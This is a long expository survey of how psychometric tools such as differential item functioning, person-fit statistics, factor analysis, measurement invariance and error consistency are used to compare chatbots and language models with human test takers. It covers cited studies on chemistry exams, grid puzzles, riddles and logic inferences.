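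The Mantel–Haenszel ratio and the regression give different results when the difference between the model and people depends on ability. If 90 of the 100 stronger model runs had succeeded instead of 60, the model would be behind people in the weaker group and ahead of them in the stronger group. The Mantel–Haenszel ratio would fall to 1.33, a negligible difference, because the two effects largely cancel. The regression would capture the change through β₃, which would be 1.79. Psychometricians call a constant difference uniform DIF and one that varies with ability non-uniform DIF.

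Test-takers can use different strategies on an item that shows no DIF. For example, one child may pad 0.6 to 0.60 before comparing it with 0.45, while another compares the digits place by place. If both children have the same chance of success on every decimal question, no DIF analysis could tell them apart.

### Chatbots and students on a chemistry test

*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to chatbots. One test had 22 multiple-choice chemistry questions that 931 high-school students had answered while preparing for their final exam. The other was the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam, which more than 4,800 people had taken. Some questions in each test included pictures or formulas.

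The researchers gave the tests as PDF files to six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of three companies: GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5. Each chatbot took each test 20 times in separate sessions, for a total of 120 answer sheets per test. They asked each chatbot for a list of final answers. They analyzed about ten human answer sheets for every one from a chatbot and left out people whose ability lay outside the chatbots' range.

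Mantel–Haenszel flagged 17 of the 22 chemistry items and 29 of the 40 entrance-exam items. Logistic regression flagged 10 on each test. The researchers flagged an item only if the difference was both statistically significant and large enough. For Mantel–Haenszel, the difference had to be at least moderate by the usual guidelines. For logistic regression, adding the group terms to the equation had to raise McFadden's R², a standard measure of fit, by at least 0.035.

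To measure each method's false alarm rate, Zeinfeld and colleagues also built 50 placebo datasets per test, in which a random sample of people replaced the chatbots. Both groups then consisted of people, so any flag was a false alarm. Mantel–Haenszel produced scattered false alarms on both tests, at rates of up to 8–10% for some items. Logistic regression produced none on the entrance exam. On the chemistry test, its false alarms were mainly on items 5, 9 and 10, each flagged in 8 to 11 of the 50 datasets. Success on those three items had almost no correlation with students' scores on the rest of the test. They therefore recommend using logistic regression, and only on items where that correlation is at least 0.2.

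These are the ten chemistry items that logistic regression flagged, with what two chemistry experts thought they demanded:

| Item | Students right | Chatbots right | What the item demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 56% | 87% | Knowing what particles salt consists of |
| 16 | 43% | 92% | Tracking concentration through several steps |
| 17 | 48% | 98% | Applying conservation of matter to a whole system |
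| 19 | 37% | 80% | Assigning oxidation states |
| 5 | 92% | 80% | (the experts did not discuss it) |
| 6 | 92% | 48% | Reading diagrams or labels for particles in solution |
| 7 | 97% | 67% | Reading diagrams or labels for particles in solution |
| 14 | 83% | 46% | Calculating a mass from a gas volume |
| 15 | 78% | 37% | Comparing gas volumes |
| 22 | 66% | 24% | (the experts did not discuss it) |

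The chatbots had an advantage on items 12, 16, 17 and 19 and a disadvantage on the other six. In the logistic regression for the entrance exam, six items favored chatbots and four favored people.

These directions come from the logistic regression, and the published Mantel–Haenszel results contradict them. All 20 items that logistic regression flagged on the two tests also appear in the Mantel–Haenszel list, each with the opposite direction. Zeinfeld and colleagues attribute some of these reversals to the adjustment for ability. But the chatbots averaged 76% on the whole chemistry test and the students 71%, and with scores that close, adjusting for ability could hardly turn a 44-point deficit on item 6 into an advantage. More likely, someone swapped the labels in the Mantel–Haenszel list.

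Average scores differed by five points, but scores on single items differed by up to 50 points, in both directions. A chatbot and a student with the same total on this test therefore don't have the same strengths in chemistry.

### What the flagged items have in common

The two experts, one of whom leads the team that analyzes Israel's national chemistry exams each year, concluded that chatbots do well where a formal rule determines the answer and students tend to follow a mistaken intuition. In item 17, students often considered only the metal in a reaction, while the chatbots considered everything in the system. The experts said chatbots do worse with diagrams, subtle wording and long calculations. For example, item 15 includes the words "the volumes were measured under the same conditions", from which a student should infer that gas volumes are proportional to numbers of molecules. Item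 14 gives the volume of one mole of gas, which applies to the gases in the reaction but not to the liquids.

The diagrams are the most convincing part of this account, because other studies have also found that models of that period misread pictures. The point about long calculations is weaker, because item 16 also takes several steps, each depending on the one before, and the chatbots beat the students on it by 49 points. The prompt may matter too, because a chatbot that lists only its final answers may do little of the written work that helps models with long problems.

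The experts also knew which group each item favored before they explained why, and they didn't look at the unflagged items. Some of those may contain diagrams or subtle wording without showing any DIF. Expert explanations of DIF have a poor record even when all the test takers are people. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) analyzed 42,180 items from American school tests by training language models to predict DIF from an item's text. Many of the words that predicted DIF belonged to small topics that the test designers had included on purpose, so the items weren't faulty. The study suggests this is one reason expert reviews are so often inconclusive.

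A more serious problem is that the analysis treats 120 runs of six chatbots as 120 separate test takers. If one chatbot misreads a diagram the same way every time, that single weakness adds 20 failures. The effect could be as large as if six ordinary students each handed in 20 copies of their answer sheet. On a question that half of all students get right, there would be a 22% chance that at least five of the six were right or at least five were wrong. The 120 sheets would then show a success rate of at least 83% or at most 17%. With 120 different students, a result that far from 50% would practically never happen.

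Runs of a chatbot aren't exact copies of one another, so the real problem is smaller than this. But the placebo datasets can't reveal it, since they contain different people rather than the same people many times. A fairer placebo would repeat a few students' answer sheets with small changes.

Pooling old and new chatbots also complicates the analysis. Their scores formed two clusters, one for each generation, so DIF at a given level of ability may partly reflect whichever generation scored at that level. Zeinfeld and colleagues checked that their method also worked on the older chatbots alone. They acknowledge that the newer ones may have seen some of the questions in training, which would look like an advantage on those questions.

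DIF is also relative to the rest of the test. Suppose that a model understands chemistry as well as a good student but can't read diagrams, and that half the questions have diagrams. Its rest score will be that of a mediocre student, so researchers will match it with mediocre students. It will do better than they do on the text questions, which will show DIF in its favor. Researchers can't tell from this analysis whether the model is unusually good at text or unusually bad at diagrams. They have to assume that the items mostly measure a single ability, which is doubtful for a test that mixes text and diagram questions.

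Large DIF can appear even when no people are in the comparison. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared models' results on the same questions in English and in other languages. On school mathematics problems in ten languages, an average of 48% of the items showed significant DIF relative to English. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, the figure was 32% across six languages. On the flagged items, the chance of a correct answer shifted by about 38 percentage points on average. Models' results on the same problem in Swahili and in English can therefore differ about as much as the results of chatbots and chemistry students do on the items where those two groups differ most. So finding many flagged items in a comparison of models with people doesn't by itself show that people solve problems in a specifically human way.

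### Answer sheets that don't look human

Whereas DIF analysis looks at one item across many test takers, person-fit statistics measure whether one test taker's right and wrong answers across many items follow the usual order of difficulty. Someone who gets 12 of 20 questions right has usually solved most of the easy ones and missed most of the hard ones. A student who misses the easiest questions and solves the hardest may have been guessing or copying from someone else.

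The simplest person-fit statistic, G, counts the pairs of items in which the test taker got the easier one wrong and the harder one right. Suppose a test has five items, in order from easiest to hardest, and 1 stands for a right answer. A student with the pattern 11100, which psychologists call a perfect Guttman pattern, has a G of 0. A student with 10110 also got three right, but missed the second item and solved the third and fourth, so G is 2. The highest possible G with three right answers is 6, from the pattern 00111. Dividing G by that maximum gives G*, which runs from 0 to 1 and is 0.33 for the second student. Another statistic, U3, also runs from 0 to 1 but gives more weight to failures on very easy items and successes on very hard ones. ZU3 is a standardized version of U3.

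Strugatski and Alexandron (2024), in *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses*, used these four statistics to detect cheating with AI. They gave the same chemistry test and 20 questions from the entrance exam to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 times each. They then mixed each chatbot's answer sheets with those of real students, so that about 5% of the sheets came from a chatbot.

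The chatbots had significantly higher values than the students in all 24 comparisons (three chatbots, two tests and four statistics). When the chatbots scored well, they had often solved items that students found hard and missed items that students found easy. The same mismatch in difficulty appears as a low correlation across a whole test, but here it is strong enough to distinguish chatbots from students by their answers alone. According to Florida State University's *New FSU research shows statistical analysis can detect when ChatGPT is used*, the chemist Ken Hanson and a research partner had already detected ChatGPT's answers on multiple-choice chemistry exams. Strugatski and Alexandron point out that this earlier work tested only ChatGPT 3.5.

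The chatbots also differed from one another. On the chemistry test, GPT-4o's G values differed significantly from those of the other two, and on the entrance exam the three differed on every statistic except G. Strugatski and Alexandron conclude that the chatbots reason differently from each other as well as from people. The data don't establish this, because a chatbot that reasons like a student but can't read diagrams would also miss some easy questions and end up with a high G.

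In a related criticism, Maddox and Zumbo (2026) object that research using these statistics on people has often treated an aberrant pattern as a fault in the test taker. They prefer the psychologist Lee Cronbach's older idea that such patterns may come from an unintended interaction between the test taker and how the test was designed or administered. For the chatbots, part of that interaction was with a PDF file full of figures.

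Person-fit statistics also become less informative as scores approach the maximum. A test taker who gets everything right can't have missed the easier question in a pair and got the harder one right, so G is 0, as it is for a perfectly typical student. As models get better at school exams, their error patterns there become less useful for distinguishing them from people. If many students cheated by handing in chatbots' answers, the order of difficulty in the data would also shift toward the chatbots' order, and the chatbots' answer sheets would no longer stand out.

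### Factor analysis

Neither method reveals whether a test measures an ability such as "quantitative reasoning" in the first place. Psychologists infer such abilities from correlations. If people who do well in arithmetic also tend to do well in vocabulary and reading, some shared ability may be behind all three scores. Factor analysis estimates how many of these unobserved abilities, or latent factors, are needed to account for the correlations, and how strongly each score depends on each factor. In the simplest case the formula is

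*X* = α + λξ + ε

where *X* is a test taker's score on one item or subtest, ξ (xi) is the latent ability, α is the score at an ability of zero, and ε is random noise. The number λ (lambda) is the loading, which measures how much the score rises as ability rises.

When a single factor explains the correlations among three subtests, each subtest's loading can be calculated from those correlations. On standardized scores, the correlation between two subtests is the product of their loadings. Suppose arithmetic correlates with vocabulary at 0.56 and with reading at 0.48, and vocabulary correlates with reading at 0.42. The squared loading of arithmetic is then 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42, or 0.64, so its loading is 0.8. The loadings of vocabulary and reading are 0.7 and 0.6.

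In people, scores on almost all mental tests correlate positively. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and they call the factor that accounts for much of it general intelligence. Models show a similar pattern. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive like capabilities in large language models* analyzed 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, specialist knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. The scores correlated positively, and a general factor accounted for part of the pattern. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found that a few factors captured most of the structure in 60 models' results on 44 benchmarks. An earlier account of the same work, *IQ Test for LLMs* (2025), gave its factors names such as quantitative reasoning and multi-hop reasoning (combining several facts to reach an answer).

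A general factor in benchmark scores is not enough to show that models have a general intelligence like people's. Factor analysis describes how test takers differ from one another, and models may differ for other reasons than people do. In a school with pupils aged six to twelve, height correlates with spelling because older pupils are taller and have had more lessons. Size could have a similar effect among models to age among these pupils. A model with more parameters and more training data tends to do better at everything, and this alone would produce a general factor. In *Quantifying construct validity*, Kearns (2026) criticizes existing factor models of benchmarks for failing to separate a model's scale from its capabilities. In Kearns's alternative, scale influences capabilities, which in turn influence scores. Kearns reports that this explains and predicts benchmark results better.

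### Measurement invariance

A test can be fair to compare across groups only if it has measurement invariance: test takers with the same latent ability must have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. DIF is what happens when a single item violates this condition. Researchers usually check a whole test in three stages, which *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) sets out in an audit of models as survey respondents:

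- Configural invariance requires the same factors in both groups, with the same items belonging to each.
- Metric invariance also requires equal loadings λ.
- Scalar invariance requires equal intercepts α as well.

A made-up mathematics test illustrates the last two. Suppose people's scores follow the line 50 + 10ξ, so someone two units above average in ability scores 70. If models' scores followed 50 + 2ξ, metric invariance would fail, because a one-unit gain in ability would add ten marks to a person's score but only two to a model's. If models' scores followed 65 + 10ξ, the loadings would match but the intercepts would differ, so scalar invariance would fail. A model with an ability of only 0.5 would then score 70, the same as a person with an ability of 2. In DIF terms, unequal intercepts correspond to uniform DIF and unequal loadings to non-uniform DIF.

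Tucker's φ (phi), a common measure of how similar two factors are, can easily be high even when the factors differ. It multiplies each item's loading in one group by its loading in the other, adds up the products, and divides by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares. By convention, factors count as identical if φ is 0.95 or more, and as a fair match if it is 0.85 to 0.94. But if the loadings for arithmetic, vocabulary and reading are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in people and 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in models, φ is 0.97 even though the order is reversed. *Plausible but Not Valid* found that even random factor solutions could exceed 0.85 on a questionnaire with 17 items and three factors. A high φ between models and people is therefore weak evidence of similarity unless researchers also report what chance would produce.

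Tests of invariance can find an item that is easier for models than their results on the other items would predict, but they have no outside measure of ability. If a model has memorized part of the answer key and this helps it equally on every question, it will appear more able. Only evidence from outside the test, such as results on new questions about the same topics, could reveal the memorization.

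*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* and *Personality Without Persons?* both found that models' answers to personality questionnaires, which are not ability tests, did not reproduce the five factors that psychologists find in people.

### The case against giving human tests to AI

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that a model's score on a human test can't count as a measurement of a human ability until someone has shown that the test works the same way for models. They compare the practice to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot is dead.

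Sühr and colleagues base their argument on how psychologists build a test. The designers define an ability, write items that should depend on it, give them to a sample from a particular population, and use factor analysis to check that the items behave as planned. They discard the ones that don't and try again. This process gives the score its meaning, so that meaning holds for the population sampled. The SAT, for example, is unsuitable for young children because its designers built it for older adolescents. Models weren't part of the original sample either, and the loadings, which measure how strongly each item is related to the ability, may be different for them. Sühr and colleagues call this population mismatch.

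They also see a construct mismatch, which would remain even if the loadings were equal. Psychologists developed concepts such as intelligence by studying people, who have bodies and grow up among other people. The abilities that vary between models may divide up differently, and some may have no human counterpart.

They think a high correlation with other tests does little to show what a test measures. They imagine a new benchmark called IntelliBench, whose makers argue that it measures intelligence because models that score high on it also do well on other intelligence benchmarks. If those other benchmarks don't measure intelligence, the correlation is evidence against IntelliBench. All of them might be measuring the amount of computation used in training. They say the makers should instead look for predictions that would probably fail if IntelliBench didn't measure intelligence.

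Even comparisons among models can be misleading. MMLU contains 303 chemistry questions and 1,763 law questions, so averaging over all questions gives law almost six times the weight of chemistry. A developer could raise a model's score considerably by training it further on law, but Sühr and colleagues find it absurd to say this would raise its general intelligence.

The practical danger is that people trust a model's exam result as they would a person's. Sühr and colleagues give the example of three lawyers whom an American judge sanctioned for citing cases that an AI had made up.

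One possible reply is that many tests can be useful without measuring a latent ability. If a school wants to know whether a chatbot can do its chemistry homework, it can test the chatbot on a fair sample of homework questions, whatever the chatbot has in common with students. Sühr and colleagues largely accept this, granting that human tests can give useful information about what models can do and that benchmarks rank models reliably under the right conditions. They object to inferring a human trait from the score. They add that rankings are stable only among models with the same training data, so a model that beats people on one task may lose to them on a similar one.

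A stronger reply is that the argument against giving human tests to models itself depends on results from giving them. Measurement invariance is an empirical matter, and the only way to find out whether a chemistry test works the same way for chatbots and students is to give it to both. When Zeinfeld and colleagues did so, logistic regression did not flag 12 of the 22 items for DIF. When only some items work the same way across groups, psychometricians often compare the groups on those items. The unflagged items could serve as a starting point, although six chatbots are too few to establish that the items are equivalent. The general factor found in 591 models also gives some reason to think that a model's score on one ability test will predict its scores on others, even if the factor has a different origin from the human one.

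This reply supports giving human tests to models, but it doesn't justify reading the scores as IQs. The title's call to stop seems too sweeping, though it seems right to require evidence of invariance before saying that a model and a person have the same ability.

Such evidence requires a sample of models, and it isn't clear what one would look like. Sühr and colleagues ask whether a model corresponds to one person or to a whole population, since its answers vary with the prompt and from run to run. Including many models isn't enough by itself to solve the problem. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) applied factor analysis to more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard, but many of the models there are modified copies of a few originals. Treating them as independent raises the same problem as treating 20 runs of one chatbot as 20 students.

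Models are easier to experiment on than people. Researchers can give a model the same chemistry question a hundred times, with the answer options in different orders and without any memory of the earlier attempts. If its success depends on the order, the question is measuring something besides chemistry. Researchers can also train several models on the same material before a test, so that differences in their earlier training no longer affect the scores. Psychologists can't give a thousand people the same education to check whether a reasoning test really measures schooling.

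## Do models make the mistakes people make?

A wrong answer often reveals more about a solver's method than a right one, as with the children who sorted decimals by length. Researchers therefore check whether a model fails on the same questions as people and, when it does, whether it gives the same wrong answers.

### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure of how far two solvers fail on the same items, which they call error consistency:

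κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two solvers agree on an item if both get it right or both get it wrong. Expected agreement is how often they would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. For solvers with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, it is *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂). A κ (kappa) of 1 means they always agree, and 0 means they agree as often as expected by chance.

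Suppose one solver gets 80 of 100 questions right and another gets 90. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right on about 72 questions and both wrong on about 2, so expected agreement is 0.74. If they are instead both right on 75 and both wrong on 5, observed agreement is 0.80 and κ is 0.06/0.26, or about 0.23.

Here κ couldn't reach 1, because the weaker solver makes twice as many mistakes. Even if the weaker solver missed all ten questions that the better one missed, agreement would be 0.90 and κ only 0.62. A low κ may therefore reflect a difference in accuracy.

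Geirhos and his co-authors compared people with image-recognition networks, which are much simpler than today's language models. They found that the networks shared mistakes with each other much more than with people. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, κ averaged 0.33 between two people but only 0.07 between a person and ResNet-50, a standard network. It was 0.71 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network whose designers modeled it on the brain.

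Geirhos and colleagues argue that solvers who share a strategy must make consistent errors, but that consistent errors don't prove a shared strategy. For example, two sorting programs can use different procedures and always produce the same list. But solvers who share a strategy make consistent errors only if the errors come from the strategy. If two children both compare decimals by place value and occasionally misread a digit at random, their error consistency (κ) would be near 0.

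### When a solver is almost always right

The measure becomes unstable when solvers make few mistakes. Suppose two solvers each get 99 of 100 questions right. κ is 1 if they miss the same question and −0.01 if they miss different ones. If only one solver makes no mistakes, κ is 0 however many the other makes. If both make none, κ is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, used simulations to work out how many items a reliable comparison needs. Even with 400 items, the 95% confidence interval spanned about 0.2. When they reanalyzed earlier image-recognition results, the gap between people and networks remained, but many of the reported differences between networks could have been due to chance.

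They recommend choosing items that people get right about half the time. In their statistical model, κ then equals the share of answers the machine would have to copy from the person to produce the observed agreement. On easier items, a machine can get a lower κ just because it is more accurate than people.

### Which wrong answer?

Error consistency also ignores what the wrong answers are. Two children who sort decimals by length, one from shortest to longest and the other from longest to shortest, can fail on exactly the same questions, which gives a κ of 1. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection and proposes a version of κ for multiple-choice tests that counts two wrong answers as agreement only if they are the same. It also uses the probability a model gives to each option, so two models that split 51–49 and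 49–51 between two options count as nearly alike. By this measure, language models' mistakes have become more similar as the models have become more capable.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend by measuring how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong, which is a simpler measure. Across 71 models and about 14,000 four-option questions, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the wrong options. Across 349 models and a harder set of questions, most with ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Pairs of accurate models chose the same wrong option more often, even when they came from different companies.

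These figures don't show that models resemble each other more than they resemble people, because Kim and colleagues had no human answers to these questions. People also prefer some wrong options to others, and the stronger that preference, the more often their wrong answers match. If 30%, 20% and 15% of students chose the three wrong options on a question, two students who both got it wrong would agree 36% of the time. If the shares were 50%, 5% and 5%, they would agree 71% of the time.

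*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) compared models' answers with students' answers to 3,202 four-option questions in subjects from mathematics to the humanities. At least 50 students had answered each question. The models were from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and had between half a billion and 72 billion parameters. When a model answered incorrectly, it chose the students' most popular wrong option 49% to 59% of the time. The smallest Qwen model made four times as many mistakes as the largest, but it chose the students' most popular wrong option in 52% of them, only slightly less than the largest model's 59%.

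Random choice among the three wrong options would land on the most popular one 33% of the time, but the more useful comparison is with students who got the question wrong. The researchers don't report how often those students chose the most popular wrong option, though their other results allow a rough estimate. They scored each of a model's wrong answers by dividing the share of students who chose that option by the share who chose the most popular wrong one. The average scores imply that the two less popular wrong options together attracted about 85% as many students as the most popular one, so about 54% of the students who got a question wrong (1/1.85) chose the most popular wrong option. By this estimate, when the models were wrong, they chose that option about as often as students did.

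However, the resemblance depended on the format. In a second version, the researchers left out the list of options and measured the probability each model assigned to the wording of each option as a continuation of the question. The models then favored the students' most popular wrong option only 39% to 44% of the time. This version partly measures how natural a phrase sounds, so the first is probably the fairer comparison with students, who see all the options together. Both versions used models that are now old, and neither let the models write out any reasoning.

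### Mistaken rules in grid puzzles

Puzzles with open answers show mistakes in more detail, because solvers aren't limited to wrong answers chosen by the test's author. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

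For each wrong answer, the researchers looked for a mistaken rule that would produce it. They started from a short computer program for the correct rule, had a language model propose small edits to it, and kept an edited program only if it reproduced the wrong answer exactly. They found such a program for 49% of the human errors they analyzed, which came from a dataset of more than 1,700 people, and for 51% to 63% of the errors of two reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B.

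In one puzzle, the solver should color the rarest shape red and the others blue. The most common mistake was to color the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third. LeGris and colleagues classify this as applying the right operation based on the wrong property. Such mistakes were the largest category for both people (45% of the errors the researchers could explain) and models (43% to 64%). Both groups' mistaken rules also tended to be simpler than the correct ones.

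These categories are broad, so two solvers who both pick the wrong property may pick different ones. The researchers therefore trained classifiers to tell human errors from model errors on the same puzzle, using the operations in the reconstructed programs. Given one error of each kind, the classifiers identified the model's about 65% to 69% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They did little better than guessing for Qwen3.5-27B and for GPT-OSS-120B at its highest effort setting, both of which were more accurate than people. This near-chance result is some of the best evidence for shared mistakes, although it leaves out the roughly half of errors that no small edit could reproduce.

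People and models mostly failed on different puzzles. The rank correlation between people's success rates and a model's was 0.30 to 0.34, while the models' correlations with each other ranged from 0.49 to 0.82. Three of the four sets of model results came from GPT-OSS-120B at different effort settings, which probably explains the highest of these figures, but even the lowest was well above the correlations with people.

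### Content effects

Psychologists have known for decades that people judge an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion. An example is "All dogs need water. All poodles need water. So all poodles are dogs." The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises, since the same reasoning would show that all tulips are dogs. People are more likely to accept the version about poodles, although both arguments have the same form. This is called a content effect, in which the subject matter changes people's answers when only the form should matter.

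In 2024 Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and co-authors reported that language models of the time also showed content effects. On syllogisms like these and two other kinds of logic task, both models and people reasoned more accurately when the logical answer was also believable. If such errors were a sign that models don't really reason, as critics had claimed, they would be a sign that people don't either.

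*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) tested 142 people and 46 models for similar effects in everyday situations. In one question, a painting is north of a man, Ali, who then turns around. The task is to say whether the painting is now north or south of him, and the correct answer is still north. People did slightly better when the landmark was a distant city (64% correct) than when it was a nearby object such as a painting (58%), and so did models.

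Overall, people got 71% right. Gemma-4-12b, the model whose answers best matched theirs, got 61%. Across 22 groups of questions, its results correlated with people's at 0.89. A second group of participants tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same question again, so people's errors weren't just lapses of attention.

Some of these errors may come from how people understood the story rather than from faulty reasoning. In another question, coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the solver has to say whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. "Colder" is correct, and 79% of people chose it. When the question was changed to use stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1% did. So few correct answers suggest that people assumed Ali meant to heat the stew, since there would otherwise be no reason to mention the stove.

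Weaker models in the study matched people closely, but the strongest, DeepSeek-R1 (90% correct) and GPT-5.2 (87%), matched them less closely because they avoided many common human mistakes.

### Everyday and formal logic

Reasoning models can also differ from people in the opposite way, by following the form of an argument where people would consider its content. In textbook logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. Because 2 + 2 isn't 5, the statement "if 2 + 2 is 5, there is a blue car outside" counts as true, though hardly anyone would accept this reasoning in conversation.

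Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, tested seven open models on ten patterns of inference, with 20 examples of each. Four were reasoning models, and the other three received an instruction to reason step by step. On the four patterns where textbook logic and everyday judgment agree, the reasoning models were always right. The other six produced these results:

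| Inference | Everyday answer | Textbook answer | Reasoning models giving the everyday answer | Other models giving the everyday answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 isn't 5, so if it is, there's a blue car outside | No | Yes | 1% | 40% |
| You must tell the truth, so you must tell the truth or lie | No | Yes | 13% | 50% |
| You may have cake or fruit, so you may have cake | Yes | No | 36% | 80% |
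| It might be raining or snowing, so it might be raining | Yes | No | 59% | 97% |
| You may take the train, so you may also not take it | Yes | No | 16% | 38% |
| It might be raining, so it might not be raining | Yes | No | 3% | 42% |

Training on mathematics and other problems with checkable answers may explain the difference. Developers had further trained two of the reasoning models from the same starting point as models among the other three, and those other models gave the everyday answer more often.

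The everyday answers in the table come from the logic literature and from annotators with expertise in logic. Ozeki and colleagues didn't test ordinary people, who might disagree about the trains or the rain. Asking whether one statement "follows" from another also sounds like a logic exercise, and a person who had just taken a logic course might answer as the reasoning models did. When the prompt asked for what people would naturally infer, the reasoning models gave the everyday answer on these six patterns 49% to 76% of the time, compared with 9% to 31% under the original prompt. Much of the gap therefore comes from how the models interpret the question, though some of it remained.

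### Altered riddles

The clearest evidence that models and people make different mistakes comes from riddles with the trick removed. One well-known riddle asks how a cowboy could ride into town on Friday, stay three days and leave on Friday. The answer is that his horse is called Friday. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second Friday to Monday, so that the solver only has to count the days. They made 30 such pairs, each with a genuine riddle that usually calls for an inventive answer and an altered one that calls for a literal answer.

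Nine models answered each of the 60 questions ten times, with a one-sentence explanation. One hundred adults at Princeton University answered three riddles of each kind on paper. The researchers also accepted unexpected answers that made sense.

| Solver | Genuine riddles correct | Altered riddles correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 47% |
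| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78% | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 57% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 74% | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 50% |
| People | 51% | 81% |

On average, the models got 84.9% of the genuine riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, they gave an inventive answer where a literal one was needed. Fascendini and colleagues contrast this with people's errors on genuine riddles, 57.6% of which came from being too literal, but this compares errors on different questions. On the altered riddles, people gave inventive answers 11.6% of the time and were wrong 19.5% of the time, so inventive answers made up at most about 60% of their errors, still far below the models' 90.8%.

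Memory partly explains these mistakes. When the researchers gave the models the first 40% of each original riddle and asked for the rest, the best model completed 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. GPT-3.5 had a similar problem with the transparent popcorn bag, where a small change to a well-known text changed the correct answer.

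People can make this mistake too. Many people, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, answer "two" without noticing that the question should say Noah. The Princeton participants may have avoided such errors partly because they didn't know the riddles, as the researchers excluded the few answers in which participants reported having seen the riddle before. A fairer test would give the altered versions to people who know the originals by heart.

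The nine models also answered without extended reasoning, and might have detected the change if they had used it. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 10 points, while Claude Opus 4.6, which recalled as many riddles, lost 63. A model can therefore recall a riddle well and still interpret the altered version correctly.

### Does a shared bias mean a shared process?

Models learn from text written by people who have these biases. If writers often accept bad arguments for conclusions they believe, a model that learns to predict their words could make the same mistakes without reasoning as they did. Shared mistakes alone therefore don't show that models reason the way people do.

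Simple copying is unlikely to explain all of models' human-like mistakes, because models also make them on newly written questions. Studdiford and Lupyan found that models' answers still helped predict people's accuracy after accounting for how common the word sequences were and how predictable the text was to a small, older language model. The mistakes could still come from subtler patterns in the training text, such as stories tending to mention a stove only when someone is going to cook.

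They also looked for the source of the resemblance in the models' attention heads, which pass information between the words of a prompt. Some heads affected the answer mainly when an irrelevant detail changed, such as a painting becoming a mountain, and others mainly when the relation changed, such as north becoming south. Switching off the heads sensitive to irrelevant details quickly made the models less like people. Switching off the heads sensitive to the relation had less effect than switching off heads at random.

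Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that pattern matching makes the models human-like, and that people probably rely on it too. The experiment supports the claim about models, but the claim about people rests only on the similarity between their answers and the models' answers, because researchers cannot switch off the corresponding parts of a participant's brain.

The origin of a bias and the process behind it are also separate questions. A person may learn from experience that stew and stoves go with warmth, while a model learns it from text, and both may then answer by the same kind of association. Researchers could test whether models copy a bias from text by training some small models on material about an invented world that includes biased arguments, and others on the same material without them. If both groups showed the bias, it would have to have a source other than copying.

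The grid puzzles are a partial test of this kind. GPT-OSS-120B's mistaken rules were simpler than the correct ones at every effort setting, and the difference grew from 19% at high effort to 29% at low effort, measured by program length against a control. The model's training was the same each time, so copied human mistakes can't by themselves explain the change. LeGris and colleagues suggest that both people and models settle for a rule that seems good enough when finding a better one would take more work. That would be a real similarity but a broad one, because any solver that tries simple rules first and stops early will make such mistakes, however it finds the rules.

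## Do models work longer on the problems that take people longer?

Settling for the first simple rule saves effort, which researchers can measure separately from the answer. For people, they usually measure response time, which Sternberg used to distinguish two ways of searching a memorized list. For reasoning models, they count reasoning tokens instead of seconds because, as MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains, seconds depend more on the hardware than on the work a problem takes. METR also uses human time in its time horizons, but to predict whether a model will succeed, not how much it will write.

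### Comparing seconds with tokens

Researchers give the same problems to a group of people and a model. For each problem, they take people's mean response time and the model's number of reasoning tokens, convert both to logarithms, and compute the correlation across problems. On a logarithmic scale, going from 2 seconds to 4 counts as much as going from 30 to 60, so a single five-minute puzzle can't dominate the result. If the tokens doubled whenever the time doubled, the correlation would be 1, whether the model wrote ten tokens or a thousand for each second people took.

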